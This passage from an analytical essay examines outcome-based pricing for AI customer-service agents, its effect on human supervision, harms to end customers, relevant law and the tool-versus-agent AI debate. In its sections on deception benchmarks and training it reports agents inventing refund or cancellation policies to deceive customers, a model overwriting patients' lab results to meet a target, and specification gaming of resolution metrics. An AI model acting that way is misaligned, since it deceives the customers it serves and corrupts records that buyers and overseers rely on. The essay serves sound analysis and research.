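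A vendor in that position can encourage the buyer to drop the approval, but it can also keep its agent away from cases that need approval. An all-or-nothing fee can therefore reduce supervision, or reduce the use of AI in work that needs supervision. The result depends largely on whether the buyer can drop the approval. A bank, for example, can't drop it for payments that an employee is required to confirm.

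Zendesk now also sells an Unlimited plan, introduced in November 2026, which charges the same whether AI or a person solves the issue. Two of the best-known vendors in outcome pricing introduced terms within eight months of each other under which they earn money when a person takes part.

### Is the payment rule the cause?

Better models explain much of the increase in autonomy. Intercom has charged $0.99 per resolution for Fin since 2023, so the price can't explain why improvements came when they did, but a new model sometimes can. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* says the resolution rate at a large gaming customer rose overnight from 68% to 75% when Fin switched to Apex. The customer's unresolved conversations fell by 22% while its price per resolution stayed the same.

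Other companies' models mattered before that. Anthropic's *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates* credits its Claude models with Fin's average resolution rate of 51%. OpenAI's *Intercom's three lessons for creating a sustainable AI advantage* (2025) says Intercom designed its system to evolve with each new model, so that the company can release new capabilities in days. Both companies sell models and have reason to claim credit, but Intercom's account of Apex gives the model similar importance.

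The payment rule may still have encouraged Intercom to build Apex. Each extra point of resolution rate was worth about $1 million a year at Fin's volume, and Intercom says Apex also costs less to run. Those potential gains give Intercom good reason to employ a 60-person AI group. But outcome pricing evidently isn't necessary for that kind of investment, since Cursor, a code editor that charges for seats plus usage, announced its own specially trained model a week earlier, according to Intercom.

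Products sold in other ways have widened in all four respects too.

| How autonomy widened | Product sold by result | Product sold another way |
|---|---|---|
| More kinds of task | Fin qualifies sales leads | Slackbot, included in some Slack plans, flags stalled sales deals |
| More permission to act | Fin issues refunds during calls | Devin, billed by usage, writes changes to a buyer's code |
| Fewer handovers | Fin resolves a larger share of conversations | Atlassian's agent resolves conversations without a fee for each |
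| Longer unattended work | Fin resumes a Procedure after an approval | Coding agents work alone for hours |

Slack, which Salesforce owns, is a useful comparison because it earns nothing extra when its agents succeed. Slack's *The Front Door to the Agentic Enterprise* says that Slackbot comes with some plans and that other Salesforce customers can use credits. A November 2026 release let buyers start a coding agent automatically from a message or at a set time of day, and added a human review step for AI-written content in automated workflows. Much like Fin, Slack is adding both autonomy and supervision, even though Slack isn't paid by result.

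ITWeb's *Salesforce deploys new AI agents amid rising AI adoption* (2026) describes Salesforce agents for support, personnel questions, shopping, supply chains and sales, and says the company starts each agent with one job and then gives it more complex work. Salesforce charges for its agents in several ways, so it has a reason to expand their work however the buyer pays.

Coding agents are the strongest evidence against outcome pricing as the main cause of greater autonomy. They do some of the longest unattended work of any commercial AI agent, yet their makers charge mostly for usage. A vendor that charges for usage earns more when an agent runs longer, while one that charges a flat fee per resolution earns the same and has higher costs. If payment rules shape autonomy, they should lead to longer runs under usage pricing and fewer handovers to humans under outcome pricing. The market roughly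 fits this pattern, although the difference between writing software and answering customers would produce much of it anyway.

Competition is another explanation. Intercom says Fin wins more than 70% of its contests with rivals such as Decagon and Sierra, and it advertises tests in which customers compared how much each agent resolved. A buyer that pays by the seat would also prefer the agent that leaves less work for its staff, so vendors would compete on resolution rates under any pricing model, though perhaps less intensely.

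These contests don't show whether payment per outcome affects autonomy, because they don't compare vendors that charge differently but are otherwise alike. Salesforce could run a better test, since it has charged $2 both per conversation and per resolution. It could randomly assign similar buyers to one of the two pricing methods for the same agent, then compare how often the agent handed over conversations and which permissions the buyers granted. If the per-resolution group had fewer handovers and no more repeat complaints, the fee would have encouraged useful autonomy. If it had fewer handovers but more repeat complaints, the agent would have been keeping conversations it should have passed on.

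Sierra says outcome pricing leaves open "whether there's a person in the loop." That is true of a contract that pays for a processed insurance claim no matter who works on it. It is false of a contract with Zendesk's all-or-nothing rule, and only partly true of Fin, which earns its fee when a person is involved only if the buyer planned that involvement.

Sierra also says that outcome pricing works only where software is already highly autonomous. If so, a survey would find that agents priced by outcome are more autonomous than others even if the pricing had no effect on autonomy, because vendors would have chosen it for products that could already work alone. With Fin's planned handoffs, for example, a change in the product led to a change in price. Buyers were already using Fin for supervised work when Intercom decided to charge for that work.

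## What happens to the people the AI agent deals with?

The end customer has no say in which results earn the vendor a fee. In ordinary customer support this often does little harm, because most buyers want their customers' problems solved. But the vendor can also earn a fee for a result the end customer didn't want.

Sierra writes that "our incentives are aligned", meaning its own and the buyer's. The end customer's interests can differ, depending on the outcome being billed. A resolved support conversation, one of Sierra's examples, can benefit all three. But its examples also include a "saved cancellation", which starts with someone who wants to leave, and an upsell, which often starts with someone who asked about something else.

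### Saved cancellations and upsells

Suppose a gym charges $30 a month and pays a vendor $10 for each member the AI agent persuades to stay. A member who has stopped going asks to cancel. The agent wrongly tells them they must give three months' notice, so they pay another $90. The gym keeps $80 of that and the vendor gets $10.

Checking the vendor's bill more carefully wouldn't help this member, because the member did stay and the bill is accurate. Buyers have a reason to look for false resolutions, which cost them money, but the gym has no immediate reason to complain here.

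Some saved cancellations are good for the member, who might not have known about a free pause or a $15 off-peak plan and might be glad to hear of it. The vendor earns $10 whether or not the member benefits. A contract could make the fee depend on the member still visiting the gym three months later, but the gym would have to want that condition, which it might if it worries about bad reviews and refund claims.

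A fee for upselling gives the vendor a similar reason to put the sale first. Fin's terms for online shops avoid this. When a shopper asks for gift ideas and Fin recommends products, the shop pays $0.99 for the answer and, according to Sher, nothing extra if the shopper buys. Intercom earns the same from a $20 gift as from a $200 one. But the shop still prefers the $200 sale, and it could tell any agent to recommend expensive products, regardless of how the shop pays the vendor.

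Sierra negotiates its contracts privately, so outsiders can't tell how many of them pay for saved cancellations or upsells, or what safeguards they contain.

### What people say about AI agents

Some end customers have noticed the conflict of interest. Intercom's *Announcing ‘The 2026 AI Sentiment Report’* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,000 customers, some of whom suspected that AI shopping assistants put the business first. One assumed the AI was "programmed to consider the company's bottom line".

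In the same survey, 49% described their overall experience with AI as positive, up nine percentage points from 2025. Halfway through, Intercom showed all respondents a short video of an AI agent resolving a real query, and the positive share rose to 74%. The 49% is the better guide to people's experience, because the vendor chose a video of a success, which gives little indication of how often agents fail.

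Even the 49% comes from Intercom, which sells AI agents, but some of its other findings are less flattering to its product. Among respondents, 54% would trust AI with simple issues but not complex ones. Respondents worried less about accuracy than about whether anyone was accountable for the answer and whether the agent could make an exception to a policy. When asked what would make them more comfortable, they most often chose being able to reach a person easily and being told upfront that they were talking to an AI.

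Gartner (2026) found even stronger demand for access to people in its February and March 2026 survey of 3,566 consumers and business customers. Half said generative AI made dealing with companies easier, but 87% said it was essential that companies using it also offer a way to reach a person. Someone can like getting a quick answer about a parcel and still want a person when a refund goes wrong.

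Neither company's announcement gives the share of people who tried and failed to reach a human. Gartner (2026) reports that 49% of customers would have been willing to use a company's chatbot, but only 7% used one the last time they needed help. Eric Keller, a Gartner analyst, attributes part of the gap to bad experiences, including chatbots that made it harder to reach a human. Some of the gap must also come from companies that offered no chatbot.

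Only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. This could discourage vendors from letting their agents give poor answers, but probably not by much. Suppose the other 73% would all have used Fin for their next problem, and that Fin resolves 60% of problems. A bad answer then costs Intercom about 43 cents in fees on that next problem (0.73 × 0.60 × $0.99), which is less than the 99 cents it earns if the end customer leaves without complaining. Intercom would lose more than it gained only if the person had at least three more problems. Many companies also have the AI agent respond first, so people who dislike it may have to use it again.

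### Who pays for a wrong answer?

A Canadian case shows how a wrong answer can cost the buyer of an AI product money. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid full fare for two flights, and applied within a week.

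Air Canada refused the refund. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline says it offered a $200 coupon. It then argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It added that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a company's website against another.

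The airline had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and tribunal fees. Decisions by a small-claims tribunal don't bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply to most companies that put an AI agent on their website.

The decision doesn't name a chatbot vendor or mention how Air Canada paid for the software, so it isn't evidence that outcome pricing caused the error. But the conversation would probably have counted as a success under most of the billing rules described earlier. Moffatt got a clear answer, didn't ask for more help and left to book a flight. Under Fin's terms, the vendor would have earned $0.99 and kept it, because Moffatt later complained by email instead of returning to the chat. A model checking the conversation might have caught the mistake if it had opened the linked page.

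Liability gives buyers a reason to care about wrong answers, but few people will spend 15 months pursuing C$650. If one misled customer in 50 did so and won that amount plus interest and fees, the buyer would pay an average of about C$16 per misled customer. That is still far more than the vendor's fee, so a buyer who expects such claims should want the vendor to share the cost.

### Do AI agents mislead people to meet a target?

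The Air Canada chatbot seems to have made a mistake. It would be more worrying if an agent had the right answer but gave a false one because that suited the company. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests for this with KnownLieBench, a set of 112 simulated customer-service cases. The cases cover eight areas, including refunds, billing disputes and subscription cancellations, and each is based on a written law or company policy.

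The test works as follows:

1. The researchers ask the model a neutral question, such as whether this customer is entitled to a refund to their card. They score the model for lying only if it answers correctly.
2. They give the same model a private business goal, such as keeping the money in the company. They don't tell it to lie.
3. The model then talks to a simulated customer, who can look up the policy. The customer starts with high, medium or low trust in the agent, and a trusting customer checks less often.
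4. A second model looks for false claims, and counts one only if it can quote the agent's exact words.

Across 18 models, agents that weren't told to deceive made false claims in about a quarter of the cases where the customer was entitled to something. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never did so, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in more than half. When the instructions told the agents to deceive, the average rose to about 69%. A buyer's choice of model can therefore greatly affect how often the agent lies to customers in pursuit of a business goal.

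Trusting customers fared worst. In the 11 models that lied most readily, the agent lied about 38% of the time, almost regardless of how trusting the customer was at the start. But only about 18% of the lies worked on wary customers, compared with 58% on trusting ones. Together, these rates suggest that a trusting customer lost out to an undetected lie in roughly 22% of cases, and a wary one in about 7%. Real people may check more or less often than the simulated customers did, so the finding that trusting customers fare worse is more reliable than the exact percentages.

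Agents often lied by inventing a rule. The researchers labelled 4,000 lies, including those the agents were instructed to tell. Of the lies in cancellation cases, 95% involved a false policy, like a gym's made-up notice period, and 90% involved pressure on the customer.

The same paper also has some evidence against the idea that commercial training will make agents lie more. Training a few smaller models towards results that favoured the company didn't significantly increase how often they lied, and training them towards honesty reduced it. These were small experiments, and a vendor could train its agent much harder.

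*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. It gave 12 models 40 tasks in fields such as healthcare, finance and logistics. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. One model, MiniMax M2.7, called the other 25 patients' lab results "data entry errors" and overwrote them with passing values.

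Nine of the 12 models broke the rules in at least a quarter of their runs. The rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Each task came in two versions, one that required the agent to meet the target and one that only made meeting it attractive, and most models broke rules at fairly similar rates in both. Li and colleagues caution that their rates don't predict how often this happens in real use, because they designed the tasks to tempt the agent. Current models broke the rules more often than their predecessors in four model families and less often in five, so buyers can't count on newer models to behave better.

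GPT-5.5 told customers no lies when given a business goal in one experiment, but it broke rules in 21% of the runs in Li and colleagues' experiment. So a buyer who has tested whether an agent is honest with customers still needs to check its records. If the agent can edit the records that determine the vendor's bill, such as a prospect's company size or a ticket's status, the buyer should compare them with a copy the agent can't change.

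Neither experiment involved outcome pricing. The researchers put the targets into the agent's instructions, but a fee per outcome affects the agent only if the vendor or buyer builds it into the agent's instructions or training. The experiments show what some models may do in that case, and they apply equally to an agent priced per seat that a buyer has told to reduce refunds.

### What contracts can and can't prevent

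Vendors usually waive the fee when the end customer asks for a person. This protects the buyer's budget but doesn't entitle the end customer to anything, so the contract would also have to specify how quickly the agent must transfer the conversation.

A satisfaction threshold, under which the vendor earns its fee only if the end customer gives a good enough rating, comes closer to what the customer wanted. Crescendo, for example, requires that satisfaction rise during the conversation. Ratings can reveal rudeness and frustration, but they are bad at detecting lies, because a customer who believes an invented refund policy may think the agent was helpful.

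An outside auditor could catch such lies by comparing what the agent said with the buyer's written policy, as KnownLieBench did. This would be especially useful for cancellations, where most of the lies in the paper's sample involved a false policy. The contract could also require the vendor to reimburse the buyer for compensation like Moffatt's. As the earlier model showed, a penalty for false resolutions can make the vendor hand cases over more readily.

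These terms protect the end customer only when the buyer asks for them. A buyer that profits when the agent obstructs cancellations has little reason to pay an auditor to look for the obstruction, so preventing that harm requires a law.

### The right to reach a person

Spain has passed one of the more demanding laws on customer service. Companies can't use bots as their only form of customer service, and a consumer dealing with a bot must be able to ask for a person at any point (BOE, 2025). Companies must answer 95% of these requests in under three minutes on average. A consumer who is unhappy with the employee can ask for a supervisor.

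The law took effect on December 28, 2025, but KPMG (2026) notes that companies have until December 28, 2026 to comply. It covers basic services such as energy, water, transport and post, whatever the company's size. It also covers other companies that sell mainly to consumers if they have at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in annual turnover or more than €43 million on their balance sheet. Banks and telecoms companies mostly follow their own sector's rules. Hiring an outside vendor doesn't exempt a company, and in a dispute the company has to prove that it complied.

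The law also stops companies that provide basic services from selling to people who contact them about an interruption or the continuity of their supply, unless the person asks or the offer relates to their problem and improves their price or service. Someone reporting a power cut shouldn't have to hear about a new boiler plan, for example. A discount for someone who wants to cancel might be allowed, though, so the law wouldn't end retention offers.

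Companies must also measure the quality of their service and hire an accredited auditor to check the figures, usually every year. The auditor must confirm that each measurement is within 5% of its true value, and the company must publish the results. The measures include how long customers wait to reach a person. They don't appear to include how often a bot's answers were wrong, so the audit won't reveal a buyer's false resolution rate.

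The European Union has no equivalent rule in force. A company can't make a chatbot its only contact channel, but consumers have no cross-sector right to deal with a person (Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*). The European Commission proposed such a right on November 11, 2026, as part of a Digital Fairness Act (Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026)).

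The EU version looks weaker than Spain's. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, the option has to be open to existing customers who can't find a solution to their problem. A company could apparently make them try the AI agent first, so the vendor could still earn a fee. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) adds that member states could go further than the new regulation only in narrow areas, so Spain might have to relax its rule.

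### Rules on cancellation

The EU proposal would require companies that sign people up online to offer an easily accessible way to end the contract, according to Libnanews' *Entrapped subscriptions*. If that means a simple button, the gym member could leave without talking to the agent, and the vendor would have fewer cancellations to "save".

Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the proposed act would ban practices that shame people for leaving, and gives "We're sad to see you go" as an example. A rule against manipulative design would cover spoken and visual interfaces (Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026)), so it would presumably apply to an agent that handles cancellations by phone. Fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

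None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the text, and on November 18 the Parliament listed it as in the preparatory phase. But EU law has banned misleading and aggressive commercial practices since 2005, and the proposal keeps those bans. An agent that invents a notice period to stop someone cancelling probably already puts its buyer in breach of them.

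| Harm to the end customer | What a contract could require | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| They can't reach a person | A time limit for transfers, with no fee | Spain: a person on request, with compliance due by December 28, 2026. EU: proposed |
| They get a wrong answer and act on it | Repayment by the vendor of any compensation | Canada: a tribunal held the company liable |
| The agent lies to keep them or sell to them | An outside audit against written policy | EU: existing ban on misleading practices |
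| The company makes cancelling difficult | A fee only if they still use the service months later | EU: proposed duty to offer an easy way out |
| The agent tries to sell to them during a complaint | No commission on sales | Spain: limits for basic services only |

Both the Spanish law and the EU proposal put the duty on the company that serves the consumer, which here is the buyer. A vendor that sells only to other businesses would be affected indirectly, when buyers ask for help complying. If an agent in Spain kept talking after a caller asked for a person, the vendor could still earn its fee while the buyer risked the fine. Spanish buyers therefore have good reason to require a log of every request for a person and how long the caller waited, which their auditors will probably also want to see.

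## Does outcome pricing show that buyers want agents rather than tools?

Outcome pricing shows that some buyers will pay for finished work. It is much weaker evidence that they want software to do the work alone. AI safety researchers care about the difference because some of them hoped to make advanced AI safer by limiting it to tool AI, which gives people information or drafts and leaves action to them. Critics replied that the market would not let it stay that way:

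1. Buyers value results, not advice on how to get them.
2. A system that acts delivers a result more cheaply than one that advises, because nobody has to carry out or approve each step.
3. Companies that sell tool AI therefore lose business unless they let it act.
4. The systems that act come to pursue goals in the world, which may not be the goals people intended.

The first three steps are about commerce. The fourth would make the change dangerous, and it needs separate evidence.

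### The debate over tool AI

Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. A tool and an agent can both calculate which action would best achieve some target, but the tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate calculation from action in nearly all modern software, so they could build a very capable system and leave out the instruction to act.

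Some people told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power over their rivals. Karnofsky replied that such developers would be ignoring ordinary caution out of greed, and should be stopped with security measures. But Karnofsky also allowed for gradual change. For example, a tool that proposes collecting more data could skip human review once experience had shown that the step worked as intended. Buyers of support agents can reason similarly when they drop an approval step.

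In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen replied that ordinary commerce would be enough to produce agents. People who ask for directions want to be at their destination. Human involvement also limits how fast a process can run. If human approval takes half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed. Gwern expects users to prefer agents unless the agents are "considerably worse", though regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow their adoption.

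How much worse an agent can be than a tool and still save the buyer money depends on the work. If an employee costs $30 an hour and needs four minutes to check, correct and send a reply drafted by an AI system, the buyer saves $2 when the system sends the reply itself. If each mistake the employee would have caught costs the buyer $40, letting the system act is cheaper as long as it makes fewer than one such mistake in 20 replies. At $4,000 per mistake, the limit is one in 2,000. If the employee costs $10 an hour, the saving is 67 cents, and the limit for $40 mistakes falls to one in 60.

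Step 2 therefore holds for only some work, though it covers more as systems improve. The calculation also leaves out harm to anyone but the buyer. If a mistake does $4,000 of harm but the buyer expects to bear only $40 of it, the buyer will accept an error rate 100 times too high.

Gwern also argues that agency should make a system more capable, whatever buyers want. A system that can choose which data to study, or how long to work on a problem, should learn more from the same resources than one that can't. An agent can also limit itself to giving advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. If this is right, even buyers who would have been happy with advice could end up choosing agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, combines both arguments. It says AIs tend to behave more like agents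 as developers train them to be more effective, and that the labs also want this because it makes business sense.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the assumption that very advanced AI has to resemble a single mind pursuing goals, and proposed comprehensive AI services as an alternative, a broad collection of systems that perform tasks. According to Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, each service delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler expects people to build agents too, but said at EA Global (2018) that they "are not central, they are products." Resolving a support ticket fits this description well, since the system handles one problem, uses a few cents of computing and stops. A market in results could grow very large on such work without any system pursuing a goal for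 long.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has revived the idea of tool AI under the name Scientist AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system that explains data and estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own. They agree with Gwern that competition selects for more autonomous AI. They admit that someone could turn their system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it what happened. Partly for that reason, they don't rely on everyone giving up agents. A Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action might do and blocks it if the risk is too high.

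### Goals about output and goals about the world

Suppose a shopper asks a support agent when a refund will arrive. One possible goal for the agent is to write an answer that matches the shop's records and refund policy. This goal is about the system's output, so anyone with the records and the policy can judge the answer as soon as it appears, whatever the shopper does next. Another possible goal is that the shopper does not come back within 72 hours. That goal is about the world, and nobody can judge it until the 72 hours are over.

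A correct answer can stop the shopper from coming back, but so can convincing them that nothing can be done. Helping the shopper and keeping them from coming back can even call for opposite replies. "Write to us again if the money hasn't arrived by tomorrow" is correct and helpful, but it makes the shopper more likely to come back within 72 hours. "Please allow ten working days" delays any complaint until after that deadline, even if the shop never sent the refund.

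A system's output can be hard to separate from its effect on the world. Developers often train chatbots on ratings from human evaluators. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues point out that this rewards a reply for its effect on the evaluator, so even training that seems to be about output can teach a system to influence people. Output can also change the world even when the system doesn't aim to. Gwern notes that drivers who follow route-planning apps change the traffic, and that people in some places accuse the apps of making it worse.

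### From the vendor's target to the system's goal

An outcome contract sets a real-world target for the vendor. HubSpot earns its 50 cents only if the end customer doesn't trigger a handoff within 72 hours of their last message, but the language model that writes the replies doesn't need any information about the fee. Similarly, a lawyer can work for a contingency fee using an ordinary word processor. HubSpot can also earn more without giving the model a new goal, for example by helping buyers update their help pages.

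The vendor can give the software the target by writing it into the system's instructions, as researchers did in the experiments on lying and rule-breaking, or by using the billed result as a reward in training.

A vendor might train its model by giving it one point whenever a customer doesn't come back within 72 hours, and none otherwise. If a shopper asks about a refund that the shop never sent, admitting this and passing the shopper to an employee would earn the model nothing. Replying "Please allow ten working days" might keep eight in ten shoppers away long enough, earning 0.8 points on average. Training would make that reply more common, although nobody asked for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the term specification gaming for cases like this, in which a system satisfies its instructions in a way that defeats their purpose.

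A vendor can get the same result by choosing between versions of an agent, without using the billed result in training. It might try two versions on 10,000 conversations each. Version A produces 6,000 billable resolutions, of which 5,400 are true, while version B produces 6,200, of which 5,300 are true. Version B earns $198 more at Fin's price but solves 100 fewer problems. A vendor that looks only at billable resolutions will keep B, and may repeat the mistake with the next pair.

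Intercom trains Fin on what happens in its conversations, though the exact reward isn't public. VentureBeat reported that the company trained its Apex model with reinforcement learning "grounded in real resolution outcomes", partly to help it tell a solved problem from a frustrated customer. Doyle explains in Intercom's help pages that the training data for its custom models come from logs of Fin's live conversations, after the company removes identifying details. If an assumed resolution counts as a success in this training, Intercom is training the model to produce something close to the billed event. Counting only confirmed resolutions would probably be better, although a model can also learn to get customers to thank it by telling them what they want to hear.

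The effect also depends on what the trained model does. When Fin announced that it would learn "from every successful resolution", the first custom models were only going to find and rank help articles. A model with that job can do little to mislead anyone. Apex 2.0 does more, since according to Fin it either writes the answer or decides that the question needs a human. Its training can therefore affect when Fin hands a question to a human, the decision where the interests of vendor and end customer are most likely to conflict.

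There is also evidence of selection. Anthropic quotes Pedro Tabacof, a scientist at Intercom, as saying that the company tests every change against the version already in use. The tests measure accuracy, customer satisfaction and response quality as well as the resolution rate, which should help to catch a version like B. Fergal Reid of Intercom also discussed such tests on the podcast Chain of Thought. The topics included "soft" and "hard" resolutions, presumably assumed and confirmed ones, and Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

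That interview also covered why slower responses get more resolutions. A slower system may be working longer on the problem and giving better answers. But some customers may also give up before the answer arrives, and Fin's billing rule would count their silence as a resolution. The resolution rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so a vendor that chose its models by that rate could end up with a slower agent because more customers gave up waiting.

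Bengio and colleagues (2026) set a much stricter rule for Scientist AI. Training must not reward a prediction for what happens after people use it, and developers must not choose between versions on that basis. Bengio and colleagues prove that under this rule, with certain assumptions and a guardrail in place, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system. Such a system would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training would push it to do so.

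Intercom's methods break this rule, because it trains on Fin's own conversations and compares versions by how customers respond. But many companies do something similar without charging for outcomes. Gwern mentions that YouTube, which earns most of its money from advertising, replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning. An outcome contract is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to acquire a goal about the world. It probably makes one number very attractive to train on, because the vendor already counts it and gets paid for it.

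Even a model that a vendor trains on the billed result may learn a habit instead of a goal. If it has learned to write "please allow ten working days", it might keep writing that when it no longer helps. A model with the goal of keeping customers away would adapt, and might start asking for six weeks if its developers told it that the window was now 30 days. Vendors could test their own agents by telling them that the window has changed, and the results would be more informative than the wording of the contract.

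The length of the window also affects safety. Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggest making agents safer by restricting what they can do and how far ahead they plan. A support agent rewarded after three days is fairly limited in both respects. A vendor paid a share of a client's extra revenue over a year would have a much more open-ended target to train on, because an agent can raise revenue in many more ways than it can answer a ticket. A 30-day window would catch more false resolutions than a 72-hour one, but it may be safer to use the longer window only for billing and train the model on whether its answers were correct.

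### What prices can show about demand

Sierra writes that if software doesn't work autonomously, "you're really just selling a tool", and that tools sell by usage or by the seat. This describes when a vendor can afford to offer an outcome contract, not what buyers asked for. If Sierra is right, every buyer who signs an outcome contract has chosen an agent. But buyers without one may have chosen an agent too, since Sierra's own grid puts autonomous software such as OpenAI's programming interface under usage pricing. If the number of outcome contracts did roughly measure demand for agents, it would support step 1, that buyers value results, and fit step 2, that acting is cheaper than advising.

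Sierra offers some evidence for step 3, that sellers of tools lose business. From December 2024 to May 2026, an index of cloud software companies fell by about 15% while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose by about 30%. Sierra says this happened because investors now expect AI agents to replace software that helps people work. Investors may also have worried that AI would make ordinary software cheap to copy, which would hurt these companies even if every buyer preferred tools. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so a better test of step 3 would be whether buyers of tools cancel them when they adopt agents.

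Vendors also have their own reason to favour outcome pricing. Sierra expects the cost of computing to keep falling, along with the price of software that resells it, but expects a processed insurance claim to hold its value. A vendor that charges per processed claim can therefore keep more of the savings. Outcome pricing could spread because it protects vendors' margins, even if buyers cared little about autonomy.

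Shashi Upadhyay, who runs product, engineering and AI at Zendesk, told customers in TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* to think of AI agents as "a unit of labor". The phrase supports step 2, because a buyer who thinks of an agent as labour will compare its price with a wage, and the agent usually looks cheap. But it is a sales pitch, and vendors use the same pitch with other pricing models, as 11x does for its flat-fee "digital workers". A buyer on Zendesk's own Unlimited plan has paid for a result and expressed no preference about whether software or an employee produces it.

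Lower cost may not be the main attraction for long. Eoghan McCabe told VentureBeat that buyers were first excited about doing support much more cheaply, and now see a chance to give customers "a far better experience". If McCabe is right, step 2 matters less than it seems, because a buyer who wants better service might get it from an employee with a good tool. Whether it would be better depends on whether customers prefer an immediate answer or a person's judgement, and many probably want each at different times.

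The small share of outcome contracts is only weak evidence against step 1, because buyers can value results and still fail to agree with a vendor on how to count them. The figures have no bearing on step 2, because an agent saves the same amount of work under any pricing plan.

Outsourcing is a stronger objection to using prices as evidence. Human-staffed call centres charged per resolved call before AI agents existed, and nobody would take those contracts as a sign that the client wanted software. The contracts support step 1, but they also show that a buyer can want a result without wanting an agent. Outsourcing firms that use AI as a tool can still compete with agents today. In the earlier example, an employee at $10 an hour could check and send a drafted reply for 67 cents. With another ten cents for computing, the firm could settle a ticket for 77 cents before overheads, which is below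 Fin's list price. Tool AI can therefore serve a market for results, at least where wages are low. But a vendor whose agent acts alone could cut its price, because it mainly has to cover the ten cents for computing.

The growth of agents sold by the token or the seat weakens the case for using outcome contracts to measure demand, because so much of the demand shows up elsewhere. But it supports the commercial argument that buyers want agents rather than tools. In Intercom's announcement of Apex, McCabe names customer service and coding, and perhaps law, as the only fields where generative AI has had a material commercial effect so far. Coding agents bring in billions of dollars a year even though their buyers pay for failed attempts. Those buyers evidently want software that acts, and want it enough to accept the risk of failure themselves.

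Most of this evidence comes from work where mistakes do little harm or someone can reverse them. Karnofsky was writing about AI far more intelligent than people, and a shop's decision to let software refund a kettle is little evidence of whether anyone would let such a system act unchecked. Gwern's concession about rare disasters applies here, as does the problem that buyers don't count harm to others.

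Fin's terms allow a cleaner test because a planned handoff costs the same as a resolution. A buyer that keeps an employee in a procedure must therefore value the employee's check at more than the wage. The share of procedures in which buyers keep that check, and how the share changes as Fin improves, would show how much they will pay to have AI advise instead of act. The figure would need to exclude cases where the law requires a person, since those buyers have no choice. Intercom doesn't appear to have published it.
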